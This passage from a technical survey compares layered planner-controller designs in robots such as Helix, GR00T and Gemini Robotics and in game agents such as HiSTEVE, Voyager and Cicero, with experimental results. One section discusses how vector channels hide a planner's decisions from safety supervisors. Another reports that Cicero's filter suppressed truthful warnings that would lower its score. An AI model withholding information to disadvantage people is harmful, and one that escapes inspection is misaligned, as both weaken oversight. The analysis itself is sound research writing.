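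Helix 02 adds a third network, System 0 (S0), to keep the robot balanced as it walks. S1 now sets targets for every joint in the body, and S0 turns them into actuator commands 1,000 times a second. When the robot lifts the bowls, its weight shifts forward, and S0 adjusts the legs and torso without any new instruction from S2. Figure trained S0 entirely in simulation, on more than 1,000 hours of recorded human movement. It ran over 200,000 simulated environments in parallel and varied their physics so that the trained network would transfer to real robots.

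| Layer | Parameters | Rate | Inputs | Output | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2 | 7 billion | 7–9 Hz | Instruction, images, wrist and finger positions | Latent vector | Internet data, then jointly with S1 |
| S1 | 80 million | 200 Hz | Vector, images, body position; in Helix 02 also palm cameras and touch | Target positions, for the whole body in Helix 02 | About 500 hours of remote operation for the original Helix |
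| S0 (Helix 02) | 10 million | 1,000 Hz | Joint positions, motion of the body's base | Actuator commands | Over 1,000 hours of human movement, in simulation |

The sizes of S2 and S1 and the rate of S2 are from the original Helix. S0 replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code that had done the third layer's job.

S0 sets the final motor commands, but it is hard to say how much authority that gives it. Figure trained it to follow S1's targets smoothly and keep the robot upright. If a target would tip the robot over, S0 may well depart from it, which would give it a limited ability to replace S1's actions. However, S0 receives no camera images, so it could not stop the robot from walking into a child.

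Helix 02 used this arrangement to unload and reload a dishwasher across a full-sized kitchen, completing 61 actions in a continuous four-minute run. The robot closed a drawer with its hip when its hands were full. The run is good evidence that three layers can work together for several minutes, but it was a company demonstration and included no comparison with a robot that lacks one of the layers.

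NVIDIA's GR00T line uses the same two names. In GR00T N1 (March 2025), the VLM runs at about 10 Hz and an action network outputs movements at 120 Hz. Together they have about 2.2 billion parameters, more than half of them in the VLM. The VLM again passes numbers to the action network, but more of them, because the action network uses the VLM's internal representation of every part of the image and instruction.

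GR00T's action network gets the robot's joint positions directly, but it has no camera input of its own, so all its information about the room comes through the VLM. Helix's S1 can respond to a moving cup between two outputs of S2, whereas GR00T's action network has to wait for the VLM to process a new image. The two designs therefore react to changes in their surroundings at quite different speeds, even though their diagrams look alike and their control rates are similar.

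NVIDIA trained N1's two networks jointly, as Figure did. For N1.5, later that year, it kept the VLM frozen during robot training so that learning to move would not damage what the VLM had learned about language. For N1.6, it unfroze only the VLM's top layers. Joint training lets the slow network adapt to the fast one, but it risks damaging the general knowledge that was the reason for using a VLM.

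Helix and Gemini Robotics divide the work at different points, although both are usually described as a slow brain with a fast body. Gemini's planner chooses steps that last from seconds to minutes, and it directs a VLA that understands sentences. Helix's S2 and S1 together do roughly what that VLA does. Gemini's planner could be put on top of Helix, and the resulting system would have one boundary between the planner and S2 and another between S2 and S1. A count of how often "the split" recurs therefore depends heavily on which kind of boundary is counted.

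### What gets through each channel

Language instructions leave out most of the details a controller needs to move the robot. "Pack the rain jacket" does not specify where to grip the jacket, how to fold it or how much force the zip can withstand. The planner may have inferred some of this from the image, but the controller can use it only if the planner passes it on in a form the controller was trained on.

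A vector can carry far more information than a short verbal instruction. An instruction of ten words, each from a vocabulary of 50,000, can distinguish at most 50,000^10 cases, which is about 156 bits. A vector of 1,000 16-bit numbers can hold 16,000 bits, about a hundred times as much. The vector's length is only an example, and a trained network will not use all of that capacity. But a vector can easily represent "slightly left of the handle, and gently", along with distinctions that no language has words for.

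Designers can also have the planner send more detailed instructions that people can still read. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control* trains VLAs on commands at several levels of detail, from subtasks down to motions and points in the image. In HAMSTER (Li and colleagues, 2025), the planner draws a rough path on the camera image for the controller to follow. A person can check this path as easily as a sentence, and it shows much more precisely where the hand will go, but it leaves out force and timing.

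The advantage of language is that people and other programs can check it. If the kitchen planner sends "put the pan on the floor" while a child is nearby, a semantic safety check can catch the instruction before the arm moves. An engineer can also find the instruction in the log afterwards and see that the error came from the planner, not the controller. The failure percentages for Gemini Robotics depend on distinguishing planner errors from controller errors.

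In a design like Helix, the same decision would be encoded somewhere in the vector. A safety check could still read the person's request, "clear the table", but that request is harmless. It could also monitor the arm, but once the pan is visibly heading for the floor, the check has to run as fast as the controller. It could not examine the step in between, where the mistake was made. Safety filters avoid this problem because they don't need access to the plan.

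Engineers could get some of this back by training another network to translate the vectors into sentences. But the translation might be wrong in the unusual cases that matter, and they would have to retrain the translator whenever they retrained S2. *DIAL* (2026) instead gives the vectors a more definite meaning. The slow part predicts a future state of the scene in its internal representation, and the fast part then acts to reach that state. A supervisor could in principle compare the prediction with what happens next, but it would still need a way to tell that a predicted scene is dangerous.

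A supervisor can read what the planner instructed the controller to do, but a controller with poor steerability may do something else, or the arm may hit something on the way. Written reasoning from a VLA has a similar weakness. The Gemini Robotics Team reports that it helps people predict the robot's next steps, but this does not guarantee that the movement follows from the text. Below the level of sentences, Gemini's VLA passes information as numbers, as Helix does. The language channel still gives a supervisor one good place to look, at the boundary between planner and controller, where the most consequential choices are made.

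### How far speed explains the split

S2 produces 7 to 9 vectors a second, or one every 111 to 143 milliseconds. S1 takes a step every 5 milliseconds, so it takes 22 to 29 steps using each vector. Between vectors, a hand moving at one metre a second travels 11 to 14 centimetres, which is more than the width of a cup.

The information in the vector is older than that. If S2 starts on a new image as soon as it finishes the last one, the image behind each vector is 111 to 143 milliseconds old when the vector arrives. The image is twice as old just before the next vector arrives, and the hand has moved 22 to 29 centimetres since it was taken. A robot that steered its hand by S2 alone would miss the cup unless it moved slowly.

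Figure accounts for the delay during training by giving S2 slightly older images than S1. The gap matches the delay on the real robot, so S1 learns to work with out-of-date vectors. This should work well as long as the delay stays about the same. If a processor slowed down, S1 would have to work with a delay it wasn't trained for.

A delay of this size does no harm in most household tasks, because what the vector represents changes slowly. The cactus is still the desert item a quarter of a second later. S1 has its own images, so it can correct the hand's path and follow an object that moves a little. In Figure's example, two robots hand groceries to each other, and each robot's S1 adjusts to the partner's movements while S2's goal stays the same. The delay matters when the goal should change. If a child reaches for the bowl the robot is about to pick up, S1 will keep moving the hand toward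 it until a new vector arrives, unless its training covers the case.

Balance needs faster correction. A standing robot behaves roughly like a stick balanced on end. If its weight is concentrated one metre above the ankles, an uncorrected lean can grow by a factor of 2.7 about every 0.32 seconds. Over 143 milliseconds the lean can grow by more than half, so S2 could not keep the robot upright. Over 5 milliseconds it grows by less than 2%, so on this estimate S1 is fast enough for simple standing. Contact is a better reason for S0 to run at 1,000 Hz, because forces can change within a few milliseconds when a foot hits the floor or a finger meets a plate.

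These figures show that some part of the system has to be fast, but not that it has to be a separate network. A single model running at 8 Hz could predict 25 actions at a time and supply commands at 200 Hz. The arm would move just as smoothly but react later. If computing each set of actions takes the full 125 milliseconds, each action is based on an image that is on average 12 + 25 = 37 steps old, or 185 milliseconds, which is long enough for a dropped cup to fall 17 centimetres.

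S1's advantage is smaller than one would expect from its 200 Hz rate, because it depends on how often the sensors provide new data. With cameras that take 60 pictures a second, S1 would get a new image only about every third step and would rely on joint positions and touch in between. It would still detect the slipping cup many times sooner than the single model.

Many manipulation tasks don't need such quick reactions. The first Gemini Robotics VLA, in March 2025, took about 250 milliseconds from camera image to action and used chunks to control a robot at 50 Hz. It could fold paper and pack a lunch box. Version 2.5 runs on cloud servers, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*, which adds delay. Google still reports a 96% success rate for humanoids assembling car parts with it in Mercedes-Benz factories, where the delay probably matters less because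 the parts stay where they are put. For connections that are too slow or unreliable, Parada offers developers a lighter VLA that runs on the robot.

Faster computing weakens the argument too. S2 would have to run 22 to 29 times faster to match S1's 200 Hz, but a combined network could be useful at a lower rate. At 50 Hz, it would produce a new output every 20 milliseconds, as often as many cameras deliver a picture. Gat said in the 1990s that a planner could go inside the controller if it was fast enough. A 50 Hz network would be fast enough for picking up cups, though probably not for walking. It would also have to share a battery-powered robot's limited computing power, and running seven billion parameters at 50 Hz to close a hand would waste that power.

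Speed matters less directly at the boundary between Gemini's planner and its VLA. Steps there last for seconds, so even a slow model could keep up. Google uses two models because each is better at its own job. But the VLA has to be small partly because it has to be fast, and its small size is one reason it plans less well. The planner also has one urgent task, detecting when a step is over. The Gemini Robotics Team found that many models took so long to judge success that the robot had moved on before they finished.

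Figure's reason for the split, that general knowledge comes only in the form of a large, slow VLM, may now be weaker. Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026) reports that Helix 2.5, released in September 2026, did not start from a VLM. Figure trained it from random initial values on a large collection of data about human behaviour, then taught it to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. In 30 homes where Figure had collected no data, the robot succeeded in 56% of trials, against 9% for the same network without the behavioural training. Figure did not compare this with starting from a VLM, so the result does not show that internet training is useless, but Figure now has another source of generality besides a slow, internet-trained model. It is unclear whether Helix 2.5 keeps the three layers. If it does, Figure's original reason no longer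 explains all of them.

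## Game-playing agents and the check that a step is finished

A planner that gives one instruction at a time needs a way to tell when to give the next. Gemini's planner judges this itself, while Figure's original Helix took the signal from its fast network. Games are a good place to study the problem because researchers can run the same long task many times without breaking anything. In Minecraft, where players dig up blocks and craft them into tools, an iron pickaxe requires wood, then stone, then a furnace and smelted iron. An agent that leaves the forest without any wood will fail at every later step, even if its plan is good.

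### Options

Reinforcement learning has had a precise definition of a subtask since the 1990s. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, defined an option as a combination of

- a policy π, which chooses the actions while the option runs,
- an initiation set I, which contains the states where the option may start, and
- a termination condition β, which gives the probability β(s) that the option ends when the agent arrives in state s.

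In their example, an option for opening a door has a policy for reaching, grasping and turning the knob. It may start wherever there is a door, and it ends when the door is open. A second policy, μ, chooses among the options. Together they run in a two-level loop:

1. In the current state s, use μ to choose an option o whose initiation set contains s.
2. Use the option's own policy π_o to choose an action, and carry it out. This leads to a new state s′.
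3. With probability β_o(s′), end the option and return to line 1. Otherwise keep the option and return to line 2.

Here μ is the planner and π_o is the controller. The planner acts only in line 1, and line 3 determines how often the loop returns there. If β is 1 everywhere, every option lasts for one action, so the planner in effect controls the agent directly. If β is 0 everywhere, the planner makes only one choice. If β is 0.01 in every state and the controller acts 20 times a second, an option lasts 100 actions on average, so the planner makes a decision about every five seconds. If β is 0.1, it makes one about every half second. The same planner therefore has far more control over the agent when β is 0.1.

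In the standard loop, the planner can't end an option early. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026) states that the chosen option "retains control until its own termination condition is satisfied". The program that computes this condition, β, can therefore end an option when the planner can't, even if it is much simpler than the planner.

Sutton and colleagues describe two ways to end an option before it finishes. The first is a timeout, such as the 200-step limit for the textbook's delivery robot. The second is interruption. At every step, the agent compares the reward it expects from continuing the current option with the reward it expects from choosing again, and switches if the second is higher. They proved that interruption does not reduce the agent's expected reward if its estimates are correct. But a large model that needs two seconds per answer cannot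 make this comparison 20 times a second, so in practice a smaller, faster component has to detect when the subtask ends.

Options can also speed up planning, but a planner that can choose only from a list of options is limited by what is on it. Sutton and colleagues tested this in a simulated grid of four rooms, with ready-made options for walking to each doorway. When the goal was a doorway, the planner needed only two passes over the grid to find the best route from every cell, because each pass covered whole rooms instead of single cells. When the goal was in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not reach it, so the planner also needed single steps. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, reports a similar trade-off in the dungeon game NetHack. A library of skills nearly tripled an untrained agent's progress and cut its computation by 86%, and the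 agent kept much of this benefit when single actions were added to the library.

Sutton and colleagues trace the options framework's idea of extended actions to planning research in the early 1970s and also cite work in robotics, so the framework is not an independent discovery of layering. They wanted the smallest addition to reinforcement learning that would accommodate extended actions.

### HiSTEVE, step by step

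HiSTEVE, a Minecraft agent from October 2026, has an unusually elaborate way of ending subtasks. Tang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *HISTEVE 1.0*, restrict it to what a human player has: the picture on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. A program called the harness connects the planner to the controller and keeps a record of the goal, the progress so far and what is still missing. A long task runs as a repeated cycle:

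1. The harness takes a fixed list of subtask types and removes those that don't currently apply. Each type comes with blanks to fill in, conditions for starting, visible signs of success and failure, and a limit on the length of the attempt.
2. The planner, GPT-4o, picks one of the remaining types and fills in the blanks. The harness turns the result into a fixed instruction, for example to craft a fishing rod at the crafting table.
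3. A VLA with about seven billion parameters receives the instruction and the current picture, and outputs key presses and mouse movements at 20 Hz.
4. Before each action, a detector estimates the probability that the subtask is complete. Two estimates in a row above a threshold end the attempt, and so does reaching the limit.
5. The harness compares the current and recent pictures with the signs of success and failure. It records a success, a failure or an "interrupted" attempt, which means that the pictures don't settle the matter.
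6. After a success, the harness advances to the next subtask. If the subtask is unfinished but the problem looks local, such as a crafted item that the agent has not yet picked up, the harness attempts a recovery. If that keeps failing, or the situation has changed a lot, the planner chooses again using the updated record.

The subtask types resemble options. Their starting conditions correspond to the initiation set, and a single VLA serves as the policy for every option, depending on the instruction it gets. But HiSTEVE ends a subtask in two steps. The detector makes a fast guess that stops the attempt, and a separate verification determines whether the attempt counts. A false signal from the detector therefore wastes time, but the system need not record the attempt as progress.

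The verification also updates the number of items the agent still needs. If the agent needs r more logs and the pictures confirm Δ new ones, the harness sets the remaining need to max(0, r − Δ), so an agent that needed three logs and has visibly gained two will look for one more. A log counts only when it appears in the inventory, so breaking a block of wood isn't enough.

Supervision is split among several components. The planner selects the subtask, the detector or the time limit ends it, and the verification step approves or rejects the result. None of them can replace a key press chosen by the VLA. If the VLA is chopping at the wrong tree, the planner, the most abstract component, cannot select another subtask until the detector, a small classifier, ends the current one or the time limit expires.

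### How good is the detector?

Tang, Guan and colleagues tested the detector on 4,674 moments from recordings of human play, half before the subtask was complete and half after. It classified 86.3% correctly. GPT-5.5, given the same pictures and instruction, classified 78.0% correctly, and GPT-4o 69.8%. Qwen 3.5, an open model, scored about 50%, no better than guessing, because it almost always answered "incomplete". The detector has only 1.4 billion parameters, but unlike the general models, it was trained for this one task.

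HiSTEVE's detector misclassified 14.0% of unfinished moments as complete and 13.5% of finished ones as incomplete. These rates are per moment, and at 20 Hz the detector makes 100 judgments in five seconds of unfinished work. If its mistakes were independent, the chance of at least two false completion signals in a row during that time would be more than 80%. HiSTEVE's actual rate could be very different, because real mistakes cluster when images a twentieth of a second apart are almost identical, and a higher threshold would reduce false signals. Still, a detector with this accuracy should not be the only check that a subtask is finished.

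The detector is also not fully independent of the controller it checks, because it uses the VLA's image encoder and receives the VLA's internal representation of the scene and instruction. Sharing these means the detector needs less computation, but if the VLA mistakes one block for another, the detector may well make the same mistake.

### What the harness added

Tang, Guan and colleagues kept the VLA and the planning model fixed to measure the effect of the harness. In the simpler harness, each instruction ran for a set time before control returned to the planner.

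| Measure | Fixed-length attempts | Full harness |
|---|---|---|
| Long tasks completed (LongBench) | 10.7% | 25.0% |
| Intermediate milestones reached (LongBench) | 17.9% | 28.6% |
| Single tasks, MineStudio | 81.2% | 85.0% |
| Single tasks, OpenHA | 37.8% | 37.4% |

Success on long tasks more than doubled while single-task scores barely changed, as one would expect if the harness helped the agent string subtasks together without making it better at each one. Consistent with this, a final stage of reinforcement learning raised the VLA's MineStudio score from 65.1% to 80.7% but left success on long tasks at 14.3%.

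The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The 14.3% comes from an agent with the same trained VLA and without the full harness, yet it is higher than the 10.7% in the direct comparison. Measured against 14.3%, the improvement is a factor of 1.75 instead of 2.3. LongBench also has only 14 tasks, and the results vary a lot between runs. On the four tasks about gathering resources and crafting, HiSTEVE averaged 42.9% with a standard deviation of 14.4 percentage points.

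The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the completion check, because the full harness changed the handoff, verification, memory, recovery and replanning all at once. Any of these could account for much of the gain, and some may only work together. Recovery, for example, needs something to detect that it is necessary.

TaskFrame, another Minecraft agent from the same month, was built at Tencent and several universities and cannot check whether a step is finished (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026). Its planner divides a task into steps once, at the beginning, and passes them to a fast controller as lists of numbers, much as Helix's S2 does. An external procedure has to switch the agent to the next step, and the agent doesn't replan after a failure. Its tests in the running game covered only single tasks. It did well on those, killing the target animal or monster in 51% of trials, against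 31% for the best earlier agent tested.

One of TaskFrame's experiments suggests how much performance could suffer when an agent fails to notice that a step is finished. The controller made the kill in 51% of trials with the right goal and 13% with a wrong goal. With an empty goal it still succeeded in 25%, because every animal nearby was a valid target. A controller that follows instructions well will also follow an outdated one, so an agent that is still working on the previous step may do worse than an agent with no instructions.

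Both teams use a slow planner and a fast controller, but only one built a completion check. They could have taken the shared design from robotics, since both cite SayCan and Hi Robot, and the TaskFrame team also cites Helix and GR00T.

### How failures add up

A completion check is more valuable in longer tasks. If a task has ten steps and the controller gets each one right 90% of the time, then without checking, the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time (0.9^10).

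Now suppose that something detects every failure and the agent gets one retry. Each step succeeds with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so the task succeeds with probability 0.99^10, or about 90%. If the check misses 14% of failures, the agent retries only the other 86%:

0.9 + 0.1 × 0.86 × 0.9 = 0.9774

and 0.9774^10 is about 80%. By comparison, a team that halved the controller's failure rate but added no check would reach 0.95^10, or about 60%. An imperfect check with one retry can be worth more than a much better controller.

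The calculation assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently, that a retry is as likely to work as the first attempt, and that a missed failure ruins the task. It ignores false alarms, in which the check reports a finished step as unfinished. The 14% is a per-moment rate from HiSTEVE's detector, so it is only a stand-in for the share of failed steps that a check would miss.

Independence is the most doubtful assumption, because an agent often fails for a reason that is still there on the second attempt. If a retry works only half the time, the 80% falls to about 56%. Language models also tend to repeat their earlier mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) estimates that about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, a simulated household, fit this pattern, although the estimate comes from reading the failures by hand and is partly subjective.

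HiSTEVE's failures violate the assumptions too. In crafting, the VLA sometimes put some ingredients in the right places and then got stuck. The next attempt started from a partly filled grid unlike anything in the VLA's training, so it was probably less likely to succeed than the first. Retries also used up time that the agent needed for later steps. False alarms waste actions too, because the agent carries on after finishing, and it may undo what it has done.

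### What Voyager and Cicero could reject

HiSTEVE's verification has a predecessor in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), a Minecraft agent. *Voyager* used GPT-4 to propose tasks and write a short program for each one. The programs called ready-made commands for moving, mining and crafting instead of using a learned controller. After each run, a second copy of GPT-4 received the task and a text description of the agent's state, including its inventory. It judged whether the program had achieved the task and, if not, suggested changes, which the first copy used to rewrite the program. After four unsuccessful rounds, the agent moved on to another task.

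The second copy could reject a program as a failure, which also kept it out of the skill library, but it could not stop the program while it was running. When Wang, Xie and colleagues removed this check, the number of different items the agent discovered fell by 73%. This is better evidence for the completion check than the HiSTEVE comparison, because they removed only one part. But Voyager needed the check for learning as well as for acting, since without it the library could fill up with programs that don't work, so an agent with a fixed controller might lose less.

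The check sometimes failed to count a spider's string in the inventory as proof that the agent had beaten a spider. It also received no pictures and couldn't check the shape of a building, so a person took over as critic when Voyager built a house.

Cicero, Meta's agent for the board game Diplomacy, could reject an action before taking it. In the game, seven players negotiate in private messages and then all move at once. Cicero has no body or fast motor control, but it similarly separates choosing an action from carrying it out. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown et al., 2022) describes a planning module that predicted what the other players would do and chose "intents", which are planned moves for Cicero and the player it was writing to. A language model then wrote a message to fit those intents. Experts judged 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with the plan,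 compared with 83% for a version that knew the state of the board but not the intents.

Several filters then screened each message:

- One set of classifiers looked for nonsense and caught 83% of it in a small test.
- Another filter looked for messages that contradicted the intents. It caught 65% of them, and rejected 24% of all messages in the process.
- A third estimated how each message would affect the game and rejected those that lowered Cicero's expected score, for example by revealing an attack to its victim.

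Cicero's filters could block a message, but the language model had to write any replacement. Blocking carried little risk because a late message seldom does harm. In 40 online games against people, Cicero's average score was more than double that of its opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that some of its messages still contradicted its plans or contained factual errors about the game.

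### Success at the task and harm to people

Almost all of these checks protect the agent's success at its task. HiSTEVE's harness checks whether the item is in the inventory, so it would accept an item taken from another player's chest. Cicero's third filter could even work against the people Cicero played with, since a truthful warning to a player it was about to attack would lower its expected score. The clearest exception is a filter for toxic language, which Bakhtin and colleagues added to protect the other players.

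This is reasonable for a game. Wang, Xie and colleagues call Minecraft "safe and harmless", and write that physical robots would need additional safety constraints from people. A better completion check would not provide those constraints. If the kitchen planner has the robot put the hot pan on the floor beside a child, a perfect completion check will confirm that the pan is on the floor, and the robot will go on to the next step.

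## Layered agents compared with a single network

HiSTEVE's full harness changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which of them raised its score on long tasks. In a Google DeepMind study, *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by changing one part of a layered robot at a time. They also ran the same controller without a planner, which gives a direct comparison between a layered agent and a flat policy.

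### One controller, with and without a planner

Hu and colleagues used ALOHA, a two-armed tabletop robot, and ran most trials in a simulator. Their software followed the loop of the options framework, with a vision-language model as the planner and a vision-language-action model (VLA) as the controller. To get a flat policy, they removed the planner and gave the VLA the whole request.

The experiment used three groups of five tasks, with 200 trials per task and two minutes per trial. Short tasks needed one placement, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and long tasks needed two or three. Tasks in the third group described objects indirectly, so the robot might have to put "the sourest fruit" in the bowl when the table held a lime, an orange, an apple and a banana.

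There were two layered versions. In the naive one, the planner answered without "thinking" (writing out intermediate reasoning first), had no memory, received only camera images and gave a new instruction at fixed intervals. The best one combined the settings that had scored highest in separate experiments.

| System | Short tasks | Long tasks | Indirect instructions | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
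| Flat policy | 69.6% | 25.3% | 50.9% | 3 of 15 fruits |
| Naive hierarchy | 69.6% | 40.6% | 66.5% | 9 of 15 |
| Best hierarchy | 78.2% | 67.1% | 80.9% | 12 of 15 |

The naive planner made no difference on short tasks, where there was nothing to divide up. On long tasks it added 15 percentage points, and a better design added another 26.

Accumulated placement errors don't explain the flat policy's low score on the long tasks. Four of these tasks need two placements and one needs three. A controller that got each placement right 69.6% of the time would complete 0.696², or 48%, of the first kind and 0.696³, or 34%, of the second, for an average of roughly 45%. The naive hierarchy came close to that, but the flat policy fell 20 points short, probably because it often failed to go on to the next object or went for the wrong one. The same calculation for the best hierarchy, at 78.2% per placement,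 gives about 58%. It did better than that, presumably because it could notice a failed placement and try again. These estimates are rough because the short and long tasks used partly different objects.

A real ALOHA robot had to put fruits on plates of the same colour, in five trials with three fruits each. The gap between 12 fruits and 3 is hard to attribute to chance, so the results support having a planner. They support the improved design much less clearly, because chance could more easily explain the gap between 12 and 9.

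Hu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other companies' models, using Alibaba's Qwen3-VL as the planner and Physical Intelligence's π0.5 as the controller. The tasks came from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated table-top tasks. The robot had to identify two things from indirect descriptions, such as "the condiment you would put on a hot dog", and put them in a basket. The flat policy succeeded in 43.3% of trials, the naive hierarchy in 70.0% and the best hierarchy in 83.8%.

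### What made the difference

In the experiments on individual parts, the standard system used Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking as the planner and a three-billion-parameter VLA as the controller. The planner gave a new instruction every eight seconds and received a written description of the scene as well as the images.

| Change to the standard system | Long tasks | Indirect instructions |
|---|---|---|
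| None | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Planner without thinking | 47.0% | 71.8% |
| Smaller planner (Flash-Lite), with thinking | 58.2% | 75.2% |
| Larger planner (Pro), with thinking | 53.1% | 74.4% |
| Controller with one billion parameters | 41.3% | 66.9% |
| The same small controller, trained further in the simulator | 7.5% | 43.0% |
| Completion check instead of the eight-second limit | 57.4% | 80.9% |
| Planner estimates how long each step will take | 43.5% | 72.3% |
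| Camera images without a description | 38.8% | 69.2% |
| Lessons from ten earlier attempts | 60.0% | 80.3% |

One controller in the table did worse after Hu and colleagues trained it further on demonstrations from the simulator they tested it in. Its success rate fell from 41.3% to 7.5% on long tasks and from 63.4% to 54.6% on short ones. They attribute the drop to lost steerability, because extra training on a narrow set of demonstrations tends to make a VLA ignore instructions that are worded slightly differently. In the replication, they produced the effect deliberately by training π0.5 further on a single instruction, and success fell from 73.3% to 32.0%. A team that tunes its controller for the highest score on single tasks may therefore make it useless to a planner.

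Planner size mattered little. Flash-Lite, the smallest Gemini model, did at least as well as Pro when allowed to think, and a Qwen planner with four billion parameters scored 76.0%, while one eight times larger scored 73.3%. Size did matter for planners that answered without thinking. On indirect instructions, Flash-Lite scored 58.5% and Flash 71.8%. The tasks were also easy for a language model. Almost any VLM can work out which fruit is sourest, for example, and Hu and colleagues expect larger planners to be more useful for tasks like operating an unfamiliar coffee machine.

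The completion check was the best way to time the handover, and the planner's estimate of how long a step would take was the worst. Hu and colleagues corrupted the check's answers at random to find out how accurate it has to be. Errors in 10% of answers did no harm. At higher rates, false reports of success were very damaging because the planner moved on too early. Missed successes did less damage, but that may be because the errors were random and the next check usually corrected them, whereas real detectors tend to make errors in clusters.

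A summary of ten earlier attempts at the same task helped a lot because it described what the controller could and couldn't do, while memory of the current attempt made little difference. SayCan's planner got similar information from its success estimates, so newer systems may have lost useful information by dropping those estimates.

The completion check added 5.0 points on long tasks, and the lessons added 7.6. Adding both to the standard system's 52.4% gives 65.0%, close to the best hierarchy's 67.1%, so the two improvements seem to be largely separate. The baseline is somewhat uncertain, though, because in the memory experiment Hu and colleagues report 58.2% on long tasks for what should be the standard system, while its other scores match those in the other experiments. This six-point gap is as large as some of the effects, so the smaller differences deserve little weight.

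### Limits of the comparison

The best simulated system used a list of which objects were touching, supplied by the simulator, both to describe the scene and to check whether a task was complete. A robot in a real kitchen would not have this list. When the planner had to rely on object positions estimated from the image, the standard system's long-task score fell from 52.4% to 47.9%. The real robot also worked without the simulator's information, which is a good reason to take its results with 15 fruits seriously despite the small number.

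The ten practice attempts also make the comparison less even, because the best hierarchy had summaries of earlier attempts at each task and the flat policy had no equivalent.

Hu and colleagues left out moving scenes and treated latency as unimportant, so their results neither support nor weaken the argument from speed. A planner improved these robots even though nothing on the table moved while it ran, so a layered design can be worthwhile for reasons unrelated to reaction time. In a room with people, the delay might outweigh the benefit of planning.

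The most important limitation is that the flat policy was a controller trained for short instructions, but it was doing work that a planner normally does. It is a fair baseline for a team that already has such a controller and is deciding whether to add a planner. But we can learn little from it about a single network trained for both jobs from the start. Whether such a network could match a layered agent depends on why VLAs plan badly.

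### Short recordings and forgotten knowledge

Hu and colleagues give two reasons for using a separate planner. First, developers train vision-language-action models (VLAs) mainly on short recordings, which are easier to collect, so the training data contains few long tasks. A separate planner already has knowledge of long tasks from the internet. Second, training a vision-language model (VLM) on robot movements can destroy abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The planner doesn't need that training.

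The forgetting can be extreme. In *TwinBrainVLA*, Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL on robot recordings and tested it before and after on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Its score fell from 88.87% to 0.04%. Guessing would give about 50%, so a score near zero probably means that the model had stopped giving usable answers, though it may still have been able to detect the objects. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) found a smaller loss in π0-FAST and π0.5, two VLAs that Physical Intelligence had made from PaliGemma, a small Google VLM. PaliGemma answered 53.8% of questions about photographs correctly, compared with 9.9% for π0-FAST and 8.2% for π0.5.

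One remedy is to mix ordinary questions about images into the robot training, but evidence conflicts on whether this works. Yu and colleagues used equal amounts of image questions and robot data and still found a steep decline. π0.5, which Physical Intelligence trained on language as well as movement, scored no better than π0-FAST. Yet *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports that its VLA, also trained on both kinds of data, stayed only slightly behind the original VLM on most general tests. The difference might come from the amount of data, its quality or the stage of training at which the teams mixed it in, but nobody seems to have tested these against each other.

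Other teams change how the network learns. Physical Intelligence uses a method called knowledge insulation, in which the action expert uses the VLM's internal representations but the expert's training errors don't change the VLM. The VLM instead learns to predict movements as discrete codes, much as it learned to predict words. *Actions as Language* (2025) goes further and has one model write the subtask, then a rough plan such as "move left", then the action, all as text. This keeps the robot data in a form the VLM already handles well.

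*LangForce* (2026) changes the training objective so that the network's actions have to depend on the instruction. The ordinary VLA it started from could no longer hold a coherent conversation, even without images, but the modified one could. It also controlled a simulated robot better, with an average success rate of 66.5% instead of 55.2%.

Yu and colleagues instead kept two copies of the VLM. One stays frozen to preserve its old knowledge, and the other learns to control the robot while reading the frozen copy's internal representations at every layer. On the same four simulated tasks, the double network averaged about 65%. A single network of the same type with twice the parameters reached only 56.3%, so the gain did not come from size alone. But *LangForce*, which trains a single VLM more carefully, did slightly better than the double network. The tasks, such as putting a spoon on a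 towel, require very little general knowledge, so both methods may have helped for some reason other than preserving it.

Aissi and colleagues repaired the damage after training. They had the weights of the original VLM and of the VLA made from it, and for each layer they split the difference between the two into separate components, ranked by size. They then built a merged layer

θ_merged = θ_VLM + Σ_k α_k σ_k u_k v_kᵀ

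where σ_k u_k v_kᵀ is the k-th component of what the robot training changed, and α_k, between 0 and 1, determines how much of it to keep. If every α_k is 0, the layer is the old VLM again, and if every α_k is 1, it is the VLA. They adjusted only these numbers, so that the merged network would describe images like the VLM and move like the VLA.

For π0.5, the merged network answered 48.7% of the questions about photographs correctly, close to PaliGemma's 53.8%. It averaged about 90% success on three sets of LIBERO tasks, compared with 91% before merging. Averaging the two sets of weights instead gave a network that never completed a robot task, so the choice of components was essential. Selective merging worked less well for π0-FAST, which recovered to 28.9% on the questions and lost about nine percentage points on the robot tasks.

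These methods considerably weaken the argument from forgetting, because the loss results from common ways of training a VLA and at least some single networks can avoid it. But Aissi and colleagues did not test whether the merged network was better at long tasks, and a network that can describe a photograph may still be unable to plan how to clear a table. Avoiding forgetting also preserves only the abilities the VLM already had, which are limited if the model is small.

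### SIMA 2

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a stronger case for a single network because its developers trained it for both jobs. It plays three-dimensional video games from the picture on the screen, using a virtual keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes how the team further trained Gemini Flash-Lite on recordings of people playing, mixed with some of Gemini's original training data. The model outputs its reasoning, its replies to the user and its key presses as text, and a program converts the key presses into input for the game.

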